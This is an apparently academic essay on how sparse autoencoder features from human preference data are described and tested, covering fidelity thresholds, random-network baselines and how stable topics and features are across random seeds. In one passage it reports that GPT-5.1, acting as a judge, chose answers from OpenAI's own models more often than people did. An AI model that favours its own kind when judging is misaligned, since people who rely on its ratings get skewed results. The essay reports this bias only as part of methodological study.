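Movva and colleagues keep a feature if its fidelity differs significantly from zero. The usual test for a correlation $r$ computed from $N$ pairs is

$$t=r\sqrt{\frac{N-2}{1-r^2}}$$

Testing 32 features at the usual 5% level would let one or two through by chance, so WIMHF applies a Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests. Each feature then needs a $p$-value below 0.0016. With 300 pairs, this requires a $t$ of about 3.19, or a correlation of about 0.18, which accounts for about 3% of the variance in the activations. WIMHF's mean fidelity across seven datasets is 0.33, which accounts for about 11% of the variance.

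The percentages make the descriptions look slightly worse than they are, because the judge can give only three answers. The scores may be easier to understand in terms of how often the judge is right. If all the activations are equally strong and the judge always picks a response, the correlation is the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones. Under those assumptions, a coin flip would be right half the time, a feature passes the filter if the judge is right 59% of the time, and a fidelity of 0.33 means the judge is right about two-thirds of the time.

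A very narrow description can also pass. Suppose a description fits only 10 of the 300 pairs, always in the right direction, and the judge answers "neither" for the other 290. If the feature is equally strong on all 300 pairs, the correlation is $\sqrt{10/300}\approx 0.18$, just enough to pass. Now suppose the description fits only the 15 strongest pairs, which are twice as strong as the rest. The correlation rises to 0.42, well above WIMHF's average, although the description does not fit the other 95% of the pairs on which the feature is active. This is a realistic danger because GPT-5 writes each description from pairs in the top 5% of the feature's values.

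A significance test only tests whether the description has any relationship to the feature, and it gets easier to pass with more data. With 3,000 pairs instead of 300, a correlation of 0.06 would be enough, so a researcher who paid for more judgments would end up with more features with poor descriptions on the list. Requiring a minimum fidelity avoids this.

For comparison, Liam Dugan and colleagues require descriptions to score at least 0.7 in *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*. They group documents by how strongly a feature activates, including a group where it is inactive, and have a language model predict each document's group from the description. The score is the rank correlation between the predicted and real groups, so it isn't directly comparable with fidelity, but the standard is much higher. Applying this standard lowered the AUC on held-out test data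 from 0.959 to 0.953 in one version of their detector and from 0.942 to 0.882 in another.

### Choosing the best of five

Movva and colleagues use the same fidelity score to choose among the five candidate descriptions and to test the winner for significance. The judge's 300 pairs are separate from the ones GPT-5 used to write the descriptions, but the paper doesn't mention another set for testing the winner, so the winner's score is partly due to luck.

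The effect on the filter is small. For a meaningless description, fidelity measured on 300 pairs varies around zero with a standard deviation of about 0.06. The best of five independent scores averages about 0.07, still far below 0.18. If all 32 features were meaningless, the chance that at least one would pass would rise from about 5% to about 12%.

Selecting the highest-scoring candidate affects the average fidelity more. If the five candidates for a feature were equally good, with a true correlation of 0.27, the best observed score would average about 0.33. This is an upper estimate of the inflation, because the candidates often have nearly the same meaning, and if the judge scores them on the same pairs, they will also share most of their random error.

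Researchers can remove the problem by choosing on one set of data and reporting results on another. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) did this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, which tested whether SAE features help to classify texts. For each of 113 datasets, they chose between SAE-based and ordinary classifiers on validation data, then measured the chosen classifier on separate test data. They point out that choosing the best SAE by its test score could have misled them into thinking that SAEs outperformed simpler methods. When they chose on validation data, adding SAEs to the available methods slightly lowered average performance in ordinary conditions. The same fix would require little extra labeling for WIMHF. The judge already labels 1,500 pairs per feature, and scoring the winning description on 300 new pairs would add a fifth to that.

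### Pairs that never enter the test

WIMHF draws all 300 pairs from those where the feature's activation is nonzero. The test can therefore reveal activations that the description doesn't cover, but not pairs that fit the description and don't activate the feature.

The sustainability feature is active on 13% of pairs in Community Alignment, which would be 1,300 pairs out of 10,000. Suppose the description fits 900 of them, always in the right direction. The fidelity is the same whether none of the 8,700 inactive pairs differs in its emphasis on sustainability or 1,800 of them do. In the second case, however, the feature picks up only a third of the pairs that fit its description (900 of 2,700). A researcher who reported that 13% of pairs differ in their emphasis on sustainability would then be giving about half the true figure of 27%.

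A sample of active pairs gives no information about precision, so it is not enough to calculate the lower bound from HypotheSAEs, which depends on the lower of precision and recall.

Movva and colleagues report two numbers that suggest how far a feature can differ from its description in the other direction. The LMArena feature "refuses user's request" is active on 16% of pairs. But when they used a language model to find every pair in which either response explicitly refused, it found such refusals in only 8.8% of pairs. At least 45% of the pairs on which the feature is active therefore contain no explicit refusal. Some may contain partial or polite refusals that the model didn't count, and some of the weaker activations may reflect only a cautious tone. In either case, the phrase describes the strong activations better than the weak ones.

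Wedgwood and colleagues restrict the test further. They write each description from the five pairs with the largest activations and check it on 100 other pairs with large activations. With only 100 pairs, a feature would need a correlation of about 0.31 to pass, which is higher than WIMHF's threshold, but strong activations are the easiest to describe. Their count of 18 interpretable features out of 32 therefore can't be compared directly with WIMHF's counts. They then estimate each feature's effect by comparing pairs with positive and negative values, including pairs with weak activations, which the check didn't cover.

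Including inactive pairs would not be difficult. To compare preferences across datasets, Movva and colleagues had GPT-5-mini label 10,000 random pairs per dataset for each of a dozen concepts, regardless of whether any feature was active. Comparing such labels with a feature's activations would give both its precision and recall.

If the test includes a fixed share of inactive examples, as detection scoring often does, the result needs adjusting for how common the feature is in the dataset. Suppose half the test examples are active and the judge labels 90% of each kind correctly. If the feature is active on 1% of texts in the dataset, only about 8% of the texts the judge says fit the description will activate it, compared with 57% if the feature is active on 13% of texts. WIMHF's features are common enough that this problem is much milder for them than for the very rare features of large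 SAEs.

### Raw coordinates and principal components

The best way to find out what a pass is worth is to run the same test on features that nobody expects to be concepts. Movva and colleagues did this by replacing the SAE with two simpler ways of getting 32 numbers from the embedding difference. One takes the 32 coordinates that vary most, and the other takes the first 32 principal components. Averaged over seven datasets, the results were:

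| Source of the 32 features | Mean fidelity | Features that pass | Passing features that are not redundant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SAE | 0.33 | 19.6 | 18.0 |
| Raw coordinates | 0.20 | 12.7 | 10.7 |
| Principal components | 0.13 | 4.9 | 4.6 |

The SAE clearly does best, which is Movva and colleagues' main evidence that they need one. But 40% of the raw coordinates also pass, even though a single coordinate means almost nothing to a reader. Each coordinate mixes many properties. If one of them is the use of lists, the description "uses lists" may correlate with the coordinate at 0.2 while missing nearly everything else that affects it. A pass therefore shows that the description names one of the properties that affect the feature, possibly a minor one.

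The comparison is also slightly unfair to the simpler methods. An SAE feature is active on about one pair in eight on average, and its test pairs come only from those. A raw coordinate is almost never exactly zero, so its test pairs come from the whole dataset, including many in which the two responses hardly differ. Testing each coordinate only on the eighth of pairs where it is strongest would be fairer and would probably raise its score. Wedgwood and colleagues came close to this for principal components by using strong activations for every method. The SAE still had more than four times as many interpretable features, so its advantage over principal components seems real. Its advantage over raw coordinates is less certain.

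The number of passing features also varies within the WIMHF paper. Its complete lists average 22.9 features per dataset (160 across the seven datasets), compared with 19.6 in the table above. For features that pass and are not redundant, Movva and colleagues report 18.0 of 32 in this comparison but 39.3%, or about 12.6 of 32, elsewhere in the appendix. These figures may come from different runs or definitions of redundancy. A difference of a few features between two methods is therefore weak evidence that one is better.

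### Random networks and random features

Two studies of SAEs inside language models used more extreme baselines. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models, which are open language models, ranging from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They also trained SAEs on versions of the same models with random weights, which had learned nothing about language. As a control, they gave the trained model a new random vector for every token, so its input contained no consistent information about the text.

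They described 100 features from each SAE with Llama 3.1 70B and scored the descriptions by fuzzing. The control scored close to chance, as it should. The random models scored about as well as the trained one in many settings, especially at larger sizes.

The features from random models usually activated on a single word or piece of a word, such as "small" or "papers", while those from the later layers of the trained model activated on a wider range of words with related meanings. A random network still gives the same token a consistent representation, so an SAE can recover the token from it. Heap and colleagues conclude that a high average score doesn't show that a feature reflects something the model has learned, but they don't conclude that SAEs learn nothing from trained models.

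This result is less damaging for someone studying a dataset than for someone studying a network. If a feature tracks the word "papers", it tracks something real in the text, even if the network was never trained. But the dataset researcher still has a problem, because the score doesn't distinguish simple features like this one, which counting words would also find, from the more abstract ones that make an SAE worth using.

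In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept a trained language model, Gemma-2-2B, and randomised parts of the SAE instead. They trained each SAE on 500 million tokens and used GPT-4o-mini to describe 200 of its 73,728 features. For each feature, GPT-4o-mini then judged whether each of 100 passages would activate it. Half of the passages did, so guessing would score 0.5.

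- **Ordinary SAE.** The average score was 0.90.
- **Directions kept near random values.** Each feature's direction could move only a limited distance from a random starting point. The average score was 0.88.
- **Random encoder.** The weights that determine which texts activate a feature stayed at their random starting values, and training adjusted only the activation threshold and the decoder. About 30% of the features scored above 0.7.

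The gap between 0.90 and 0.88 is small, but the directions in the second case were not really random. Training could move each one up to 37 degrees from its starting point (a cosine similarity of at least 0.8), and the encoder was free to learn. The random encoder is the better test of whether arbitrary activation patterns can look like concepts, and it did considerably worse than the ordinary SAE. Still, 30% of an SAE with more than 70,000 features would be over 20,000 random features with respectable descriptions. Descriptions from the two constrained SAEs include "terms related to measurements and quantities" and "words expressing kindness and positive traits of individuals".

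This test was easy because the non-activating passages were random. Someone who knows only that a feature concerns measurements can reject most unrelated passages without knowing which measurements activate it. Passages that nearly fit the description would be more informative, for the same reason that intrusion tests need difficult intruders.

Neither study tested small SAEs trained on embeddings of whole responses, so their numbers don't apply directly to WIMHF. But a researcher could easily adapt the experiment by freezing a 32-feature encoder at random values, keeping about four features active per pair, and counting how many descriptions pass. Unlike raw coordinates, these features would be active on as few pairs as the trained ones, so the test would be the same for both. If 12 of the random features and 20 of the trained ones passed, passing would be weak evidence for any single feature.

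Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of current evaluation methods, not of SAEs themselves. An SAE that clearly beat the random versions would have better evidence in its favour.

### Broad, narrow and duplicate descriptions

The errors in a description depend partly on which examples it was written from. Paulo and colleagues found that descriptions written only from the strongest activations were concise and specific but often failed to cover the weaker ones. Descriptions written from examples sampled evenly across all strengths could be so broad that they were almost uninformative.

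One feature from Heap and colleagues' random models activated on the letters "lat" in "latimes", "superlativeness" and the surname Dovlatov. Llama described it as "Common nouns, proper nouns, or adjectives found in various contexts", and added that these might include places, people, organizations, time and concepts. It described the words by type and meaning, and so missed a simple spelling pattern. The feature would deserve a low fidelity score for this description, even though its pattern is clear. The score depends on the quality of both the feature and the description, as Movva and colleagues acknowledge, and also on the judge's reliability. For this reason, Paulo and Belrose designed their intrusion test to work without descriptions.

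Broad descriptions can also make different features look the same. Two features in the Reddit data have similar descriptions, "provides long, detailed explanation or personal anecdote" and "provides detailed multi-sentence responses with explanations", but the first is associated with a win rate 29 percentage points higher and the second with one 10 points lower. The regressions control for length, so length alone is unlikely to explain the difference. The features must differ in some way that matters to Reddit users but is missing from the descriptions.

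The safety dataset has a similar pair of descriptions, "fulfills a harmful or unethical request instead of refusing" and "fulfills a harmful request instead of refusing", with effects of −21 and −34 points. On PRISM, three separate features concern whether a response mentions being an AI. A filter that scores one description at a time can't detect this overlap. The judge could also read two features' descriptions together and decide which feature a given pair from the dataset activates. If it did no better than chance, the researcher would need to rewrite the descriptions or treat the features as one.

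### Similar models as writer and judge

GPT-5 writes WIMHF's descriptions and GPT-5-mini scores them, while Wedgwood and colleagues use GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini. Dugan and colleagues use a single Gemini model for both jobs. Language models can favour output that resembles their own. Wedgwood and colleagues found that, when judging chatbot answers, GPT-5.1 chose those from OpenAI's models 12 percentage points more often than people did. The content of the answers may explain part of this gap, and choosing the better answer is a different task from applying a description.

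Simple favouritism is unlikely to raise fidelity, because the judge uses the description to predict activations it can't see, rather than rating the description itself. The more plausible risk is that two related models apply a vague phrase in the same way while people apply it differently. For "directly answers prompts with concrete, practical suggestions", both models might treat any numbered list as concrete. Fidelity would then be high, but a reader who took the words in their ordinary sense would misunderstand the feature. The three researchers who later rated WIMHF's descriptions as clear could not have caught this, because they rated the wording and not its match with the activations.

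A judge model from a different company would reduce the risk, although most large models learn from much of the same text. Having people label some of the same pairs would test for the risk directly. Labeling 30 pairs for each of 22 features would take 660 judgments, or about 22 hours at two minutes each.

### Descriptions as a starting point

Movva and colleagues write that a short phrase will rarely capture everything about a feature whose values vary continuously, and advise researchers to look at pairs with a range of values. On this view, the filter only needs to remove features whose descriptions are hopeless, and a low threshold is sensible because a researcher can correct a rough description but can't recover a feature that the filter has removed.

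Their own work shows that this can succeed. They read the pairs with large values of the LMArena refusal feature and found that many were correct refusals of toxic requests, a detail missing from the description "refuses user's request". They then reversed the recorded votes on the 1,000 pairs where the feature was strongest and trained a reward model on the result. Its accuracy on a set of safety questions rose from 8.9% to 46.2% (guessing would give 25%). They selected pairs by the feature's values, not its description, so the many pairs where the feature activated weakly without a refusal did no harm.

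The defence is weaker for the lists of features that most readers see. Each row of WIMHF's tables gives a phrase, how often the feature is active and its effect on the win rate. Both numbers are based on every pair where the feature isn't zero, but the phrase is based only on the few pairs where the feature is strongest. Someone who reads "refuses user's request, 16%, −31%" will naturally assume that both numbers describe refusals.

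Reading only the top pairs would not correct this impression, because the description already fits them. It is more useful to read some pairs with weak activations, and some where the feature is inactive but the judge marked the description as applying. For the refusal feature, 20 weakly active pairs would probably be enough to show whether the other activations are polite refusals, cautious answers or something unrelated.

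## How topics change when a topic model is rerun

Reading more examples can show whether a description fits a feature, but not whether another run would have produced that feature. Topic modellers encountered this problem first. Two runs of LDA on the same documents with the same settings usually return somewhat different topics, so a researcher who fits the model once sees only one of the possible sets of topics.

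### Why two runs differ

The step-by-step search that fits a topic model usually ends at a local optimum, a solution better than any close to it but not necessarily the best overall. These solutions are also commonly called local modes, as in the title of a chapter by Roberts, Stewart and Tingley (2016), *Navigating the Local Modes of Big Data*.

Suppose a collection has equal numbers of articles about baseball, basketball and elections, the three groups use entirely different words, and the analyst asks for two topics. One topic has to cover two of the subjects. If the groups also have equally varied vocabularies, all three possible pairings fit the data equally well. A model that has joined baseball with basketball can't move gradually to joining basketball with elections, because the versions in between fit worse, so the pairing it ends with depends on where the search started.

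Much LDA software uses Gibbs sampling, which assigns a random topic to every word in the collection and then goes through the words repeatedly, drawing a new topic for each. A topic is more likely to be drawn if it is already common in the document and already contains the same word elsewhere. Chance therefore affects both the first assignment and every later draw, as Rieger, Koppers and colleagues (2020) point out in *Improving Reliability of Latent Dirichlet Allocation by Assessing Its Stability*. A number called the random seed determines all these choices. Reusing the seed gives the same topics, which helps others reproduce an analysis but doesn't show whether its findings depend on the seed.

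Newer methods have the same problem. *TriTopic* (Egger, 2026) puts the agreement between runs of standard embedding-clustering methods at only about 0.72 on the adjusted Rand index, which measures how consistently two runs group the same documents together. A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 is what chance would give.

### Topics that split, merge and disappear

Greene, O'Callaghan and Cunningham (2014), in *How Many Topics?*, studied non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF), a relative of LDA that approximates a table of each document's word weights as the product of two smaller tables with no negative numbers. They fitted a four-topic model 100 times, each time to a random 80% of a collection of New York Times articles from 1999. The sports articles often formed two topics, on baseball and basketball, but sometimes only one. Because the number of topics is fixed, when one topic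 splits, others usually merge or one disappears.

Whole topics can also disappear. Rieger and colleagues compared four LDA runs, each with 50 topics, on 7,657 articles from USA Today. They grouped the 200 topics by the words they shared, using a procedure that favours groups with one topic from each run. Four identical runs would have given 50 groups, but the procedure produced 61. All four runs had nearly the same topic on the Trump and Clinton campaigns, but one run had topics on video games and terrorism with no close counterpart in the others. Rieger and colleagues had chosen that run from the least typical of 10,000, so four runs chosen at random would probably differ less.

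Even when a topic reappears in a new run, its top documents may be different. *Stability of Topic Modeling via Matrix Factorization* (Belford, Mac Namee and Greene, 2017) lists the top words and top documents of the sport topic in five LDA runs on 11,527 New York Times articles. The first two runs share nine of the ten top words, including game, team, season and coach, but only two of the ten top documents. This may be less serious than it looks, because a large collection contains many articles that are almost entirely about sport, and a tiny change in their topic shares can reorder them. But it matters when someone describes a topic or a feature from its top few examples, because another run might supply different ones.

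When a topic model is rerun, the documents can stay in much the same arrangement relative to one another. *The Differential Meaning of Models* (Stine and Deitrick, 2025) fitted LDA to 24,378 album reviews, using nine different numbers of topics and ten seeds for each. It compared runs by how far apart 1,000 of the reviews were in their topic shares, not by the topics themselves. On its measure, where 0 means an identical arrangement, runs with the same number of topics differed by 0.25 to 0.33 on average, while LDA differed from random arrangements by over 0.9. Someone who uses a topic model only to find similar reviews may hardly notice a change of seed, even if it would change the list of topics for someone who wants to name them.

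### Measuring the agreement between two runs

Topic numbers are arbitrary, so topic 3 in one run may correspond to topic 17 in the next. It may also have no counterpart. The usual method for comparing topics between runs has four steps.

1. Represent each topic by its top words, usually ten.
2. Compute the similarity between every topic in one run and every topic in the other.
3. Match the topics one to one so that the total similarity is as high as possible. The Hungarian method, a standard algorithm for assigning items to partners, finds the best matching without trying every combination.
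4. Average the similarities of the matched pairs. With more than two runs, average again over the pairs of runs.

For $k$ topics, with $R_i$ for the word list of topic $i$ in the first run and $R'_{\pi(i)}$ for its partner in the second, the score is

$$\text{agreement}=\max_{\pi}\ \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\text{sim}\big(R_i,R'_{\pi(i)}\big)$$

where $\pi$ ranges over all one-to-one matchings.

The simplest measure of similarity is the Jaccard index, the number of words the two lists share divided by the number of distinct words across both. Two ten-word lists that share nine words score 9/11 = 0.82, and two that share seven score 7/13 = 0.54. The index ignores the order of the words, which can make different topics look similar. In an example from Greene and colleagues, "album, music, best, award, win" and "sport, best, win, medal, award" score 3/7 = 0.43, although one list is about music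 and the other about sport. Greene and colleagues therefore compute the index for the first word of each list, then for the first two words, and so on, and take the average, which is 0.15 for these lists.

Rank-biased overlap (RBO) also gives more weight to the top of the list. For ten-word lists it is

$$\mathrm{RBO}=(1-p)\sum_{d=1}^{10}p^{\,d-1}A_d+p^{10}A_{10}$$

Here $A_d$ is the share of the first $d$ words that the two lists have in common, and $p$, usually 0.9, controls how quickly the weights fall. The last term assumes that the agreement stays the same further down the lists. *Measuring LDA Topic Stability from Clusters of Replicated Runs* (Mantyla, Claes and Farooq, 2018) compares two lists with the same ten words in opposite orders. The lists have a Jaccard index of 1 but an RBO of 0.51.

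The matching in step 3 matters as much as the similarity. Here are two invented runs with three topics each:

| Run 1 | Run 2 |
| --- | --- |
| game, team, season, play, coach | game, team, season, play, yankees |
| vote, party, election, senate, campaign | game, team, season, coach, knicks |
| hospital, doctor, patients, nurse, drug | vote, party, election, senate, poll |

Every topic in run 2 shares four of its five words with some topic in run 1, which gives a Jaccard index of 4/6 = 0.67. A researcher who compares each topic in run 2 with its nearest neighbour in run 1 gets an average of 0.67 and may conclude that the runs agree fairly well. But both sport topics in run 2 have the same nearest neighbour, and run 2 has no health topic. One-to-one matching can use the sport topic in run 1 only once, so one of the sport topics in run 2 must be matched with the health topic in run 1. Their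 similarity is zero, which lowers the average to 0.44.

Looking for neighbours in the other direction would also have revealed this loss, but it can miss other differences between runs. If run 1 splits sport into two topics and run 2 splits politics into two, every topic can have a close neighbour in both directions even though the runs divide the collection differently.

An average of 0.44 could also come from three topics that each changed a few words, so it helps to look at the matched pairs individually. Lists with few words in common can still have the same theme. In one of the runs that Hoyle and colleagues examined in 2022, a neural model's topic on tropical storms included extratropical, southwestward and dissipation. In another run, the topic had mostly plainer words, such as storm, hurricane and winds. A reader would probably name both topics "weather", but they would look very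 different on a score based on shared words.

### How much LDA and neural topic models vary

Belford and colleagues fitted LDA and NMF 100 times each to ten collections of news, Wikipedia pages, newsgroup posts and tweets, changing only the random seed. After one-to-one matching of topics, the average Jaccard index of their top ten words ranged from 0.53 to 0.86 for LDA. The lowest score, for the 11,527 New York Times articles, means that matched topics shared about seven of their ten top words. NMF was more stable on most collections, with scores from 0.64 to 0.88.

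They also compared the main topic of each document between runs. The 100 LDA runs on those articles form 4,950 pairs, and no two runs grouped the documents identically. Normalised mutual information, which measures agreement between two groupings on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged 0.66 and reached 0.9 in only 0.3% of the pairs. Each run had only seven topics, the number of labelled categories in the collection, so the instability can't be due to having too many topics.

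In 2022, Hoyle and colleagues compared LDA, fitted by Gibbs sampling, with four neural topic models. They used summaries of bills from the US Congress and Wikipedia articles, two vocabulary sizes and four numbers of topics, which gave 16 combinations. For each, they fitted every model ten times and computed an RBO distance after one-to-one matching, where 0 means identical rankings and 1 means no overlap. The table shows the results for 50 topics and the larger vocabulary:

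| Model | Top words, bills | Top words, Wikipedia | Top documents, bills | Top documents, Wikipedia |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LDA | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Contextualized Topic Model | 0.55 | 0.43 | 0.83 | 0.76 |
| SCHOLAR | 0.76 | 0.54 | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| SCHOLAR with knowledge distillation | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| D-VAE | 0.81 | 0.63 | 0.97 | 0.92 |

LDA had the most stable words in all 16 combinations. Its advantage was smaller for the stability of document rankings, where the Contextualized Topic Model, which uses embeddings from a pretrained language model, sometimes matched LDA. For every model, the ranking of documents changed far more between runs than the ranking of words, as in the sport topic.

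Hoyle and colleagues changed the models' settings as well as the seed from run to run, so these distances reflect both. They argue that this is realistic because users have no reliable way to choose the settings. When they fixed the settings at good values and changed only the seed, the neural models became more stable, but LDA was still more stable in most combinations. This suggests that these neural models were generally less stable than LDA and especially sensitive to their settings.

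Hoyle and colleagues reviewed 35 papers that introduced neural topic models between 2019 and 2022 and found that none compared the stability of the topics. Six reported how much their evaluation scores varied between runs, but similar scores don't mean the topics are the same. Egger also measures stability by how much a score varies, in this case agreement with document labels across three seeds. BERTopic's scores have a standard deviation of only 0.026 on a scale from 0 to 1, but two runs could merge different pairs of categories and still get the same score.

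### Repeatability and recovery

A method can return the same wrong topics every time, so stability doesn't show that topics are true. Testing for this requires a collection whose true topics are known. In *Repeatability is not recovery*, Magsarjav, Mitchell and colleagues (2025) created such collections by generating documents the way LDA assumes they are written. They chose ten topics over a vocabulary of 1,000 words and used them to generate 50 different collections, each with 1,000 documents of 100 to 300 words. They then fitted LDA to each collection 50 times with different seeds. They did all this for five kinds of topic, from completely separate vocabularies to heavily overlapping ones.

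For each collection, they compared the first fit with the other 49, which measures repeatability, and all 50 fits with the true topics, which measures recovery. They combined the mean $\bar m$ and the variance $v$ of the similarities into one score,

$$\text{Instability}=\sqrt{(1-\bar m)^2+v^2}$$

and averaged it over the 50 collections. In practice the variance hardly matters. With a mean similarity of 0.80 and a standard deviation of 0.10, the variance is 0.01 and the score is 0.2002, so instability is almost the same as one minus the mean similarity.

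When Magsarjav and colleagues compared full word distributions, the fits resembled one another much more than they resembled the true topics, for all five kinds of topic. Comparing only the top ten words mostly gave the same result. The clear exception was topics with completely separate vocabularies, where the top words from different LDA fits matched the true top words at least as well as they matched one another. This exception is hard to interpret because all the words in such a topic were equally likely, so its true top ten depends on how ties are broken.

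The fits agree with one another but differ from the truth partly because they all use the same random sample. If a fair coin lands heads 57 times in 100 tosses, everyone who counts the heads will get 57, although the true probability is 0.5. Similarly, a word with a true probability of 1% in one of the simulated topics would occur about 200 times in a collection, give or take 14, and all 50 fits start from the same count. The size of the gap may also depend on the settings. Magsarjav and colleagues generated documents with nearly all their words from one topic but left the software at its default values when fitting. The result therefore shows that repeatability can exceed recovery, but not by how much in real text.

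Another cause is more serious for someone who wants to name the topics. In the example of baseball, basketball and elections, suppose there are three times as many articles on baseball as on either other subject. With two topics, the best fit now joins basketball with elections, because combining the two small groups worsens the fit least. A good search would return this combined topic under nearly every seed, even though it has no theme.

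Greene and colleagues found a similar case in 737 BBC sports articles labelled with five categories. NMF was most stable with four topics, one of which merged athletics and tennis, the two smallest categories. On a set of Wikipedia pages, five topics gave a high agreement of 0.87, but one was a catch-all whose top words included opera, stakes, race, car and engine. With only two topics, several collections gave very stable results consisting of one small topic and one that covered everything else.

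These cases also show that choosing the number of topics by stability alone is risky, though researchers still sometimes do it. *Exploring Topic Trends in COVID-19 Research Literature using Non-Negative Matrix Factorization* (2025) used Greene and colleagues' procedure to choose 20 topics. A medical reader might well prefer the 40-topic version, which had separate topics for stroke and sleep problems.

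The easiest way to get a stable result is to remove the randomness. Belford and colleagues warn that NMF would be perfectly stable if it always started from the same arbitrary numbers, and call this "redundant stability". Those numbers would still influence the topics, but rerunning the method would no longer reveal their influence.

### What combining several runs can fix

A fixed start is more useful when it is based on the structure of the data. Belford and colleagues computed NMF's starting values from a simpler decomposition of the word table, which added hardly any work. The Jaccard agreement between runs rose to 1.00 on eight of their ten collections. It was 0.81 on the newsgroup posts and 0.94 on the tweets.

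They then added an ensemble, which combines the topics of many models. They split the documents into ten parts, fitted NMF ten times, leaving out a different part each time, and repeated this with ten different splits. They then stacked the topics of all 100 models into one table and applied NMF to it. Agreement between repetitions of the whole procedure was 0.93 for the newsgroup posts and at least 0.99 for the other nine collections. For most collections the computed start had already produced agreement this high, so fitting 100 models is mainly worthwhile for noisy text with many topics.

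Hoyle and colleagues built ensembles from only ten runs by grouping similar topics across the runs and averaging the word probabilities and document shares within each group. The ensemble agreed with human labels better than the median run in 97% of their comparisons, and better than the worst run in all of them. So some of the error in a single run comes from its random start, and averaging reduces it. Averaging can't correct an error that all the runs share, such as merging two subjects into one topic. An averaged topic may also differ from every topic in the individual runs, which makes it harder to say what model the results come from.

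Rieger and colleagues avoid that drawback by keeping one real run, the prototype, which has the highest average similarity to all the others. Their similarity score for two runs is roughly the share of topics that have exactly one partner in the other run. The score can be too high because it sets no minimum similarity for partners. In 100 sets of 100 LDA runs on the USA Today articles, the lowest average similarity of a run to the rest of its set was 0.796. When they compared prototypes that were each chosen from 50 runs, the lowest average was 0.862. With ten runs per prototype it was 0.842, so most of the improvement came from the first ten. They recommend at least 50 runs, which requires 1,225 comparisons between runs in addition to the fitting. However, the prototype leaves out any topic that only other runs found. A topic on terrorism that appears in one run out of four might be an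 accident or a small real subject that most runs miss.

Mantyla and colleagues report a stability score for each topic. They ran LDA 20 times, with 20 topics each, on about 271,000 short notes by Firefox programmers describing their code changes. They then sorted the 400 topics into 20 clusters and reported each cluster's top ten words and its stability, measured as the average RBO between its members. The most stable cluster, at 0.948, was about undoing earlier changes, and its top five words appeared in the same order in every run. The least stable, at 0.335, had words like update, add, changes and support, which could describe almost any work on software.

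Each fit took under two minutes on a laptop, so all 20 would take less than 40 minutes. The method doesn't require each cluster to contain exactly one topic from each run. The cluster with median stability contained more than 20 topics, so at least one run had contributed more than one. Clustering can therefore hide the same kind of split as nearest-neighbour matching. Listing, beside the stability score, how many topics each run contributed helps to show these splits.

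## Whether concept features survive a new random seed

An SAE starts training from random weights, so two runs on the same data can end at different solutions, as two runs of LDA can. Many researchers hoped this would matter less for SAEs. If a large enough SAE could recover the features that a language model uses, every run should find roughly the same ones.

Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested this hope in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. They trained two SAEs with about 33,000 features each on the internal activations of Pythia 160M, a small open language model. Both SAEs received the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, and only the random starting weights differed. They then matched features one to one between the two SAEs with the Hungarian method, once by encoder weights, which determine what activates a feature, and once by decoder directions.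 They measured similarity by cosine, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. A feature counted as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner, with a cosine of at least 0.7 in each.

By this definition, 42% of the features were shared. For SAEs with 131,000 features on the larger model Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. Most features had either a close counterpart or nothing similar. Matching features to their nearest neighbours instead of one-to-one partners hardly changed the share.

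Paulo and Belrose also trained seven more SAEs on Pythia. About 35% of the features in a given SAE had no counterpart in any of the other eight. If every feature had the same 58% chance of being missing from each new run, only about 1% would be missing from all eight ($0.58^8\approx 0.013$). The observed share is much higher, so some features reappear in nearly every run while others almost never do.

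The features without a counterpart were often easy to interpret. One had the description "Abbreviated country name in United States Supreme Court case citations", with a detection score of 0.87. The feature matched to it in the other SAE, at a cosine of 0.10, responded to short strings of characters inside longer words. Shared features had better descriptions on average, but a good description does not guarantee that another run would find the same feature.

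The type of SAE also matters. ReLU SAEs, the older type with a penalty on the activations, gave more similar features across seeds than TopK SAEs, even with the same number of active features. Earlier studies had found over 90% of features shared between seeds, but they used smaller ReLU SAEs. A ReLU design doesn't guarantee stability, though. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (Braun, Taylor and colleagues, 2024) trained ReLU SAEs to preserve a language model's output instead of its internal activations, and found that their features were not robust across seeds.

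### The chance that a feature comes back

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measured stability for each feature separately. They trained 96 TopK SAEs with 16,384 features each on the activations of GPT-2, took one as the anchor, and counted how many of the other 95 contained a similar feature:

$$\hat p_i=\frac{1}{95}\sum_{k=1}^{95}\mathbf{1}\Big(\max_j\,\cos\big(e_i^{(0)},e_j^{(k)}\big)\ge 0.7\Big)$$

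Here $e_i^{(0)}$ is the decoder direction of feature $i$ in the anchor SAE, and $e_j^{(k)}$ is that of feature $j$ in SAE $k$. The average feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. This is much higher than the 42% for Pythia, partly because the rule ignores the encoder weights. Gerasimov and colleagues call a feature stable if it reappears in at least 95% of runs and unstable if it reappears in at most 5%. Here are their results for four types of SAE of the same size:

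| Type of SAE | Active features per token | Variance explained | Unstable features | Stable features |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ReLU with a penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| JumpReLU (a learned threshold per feature) | 58 | 88.4% | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.7% | 52.3% |

BatchTopK SAEs, which WIMHF uses, are no more stable than TopK SAEs. The ReLU SAE is far more stable but reconstructs the activations less accurately. Longer training helped, but about 8% of the TopK SAE's features were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

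To find out how much the unstable features matter, Gerasimov and colleagues set groups of features to zero and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. They removed four unstable features for every stable one, because unstable features are active on 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. Removing the stable features still did far more damage to the reconstruction, and to GPT-2's next-word predictions when they fed the reconstruction back into the model. Stable features therefore carry most of the signal, and not just because there are more of them.

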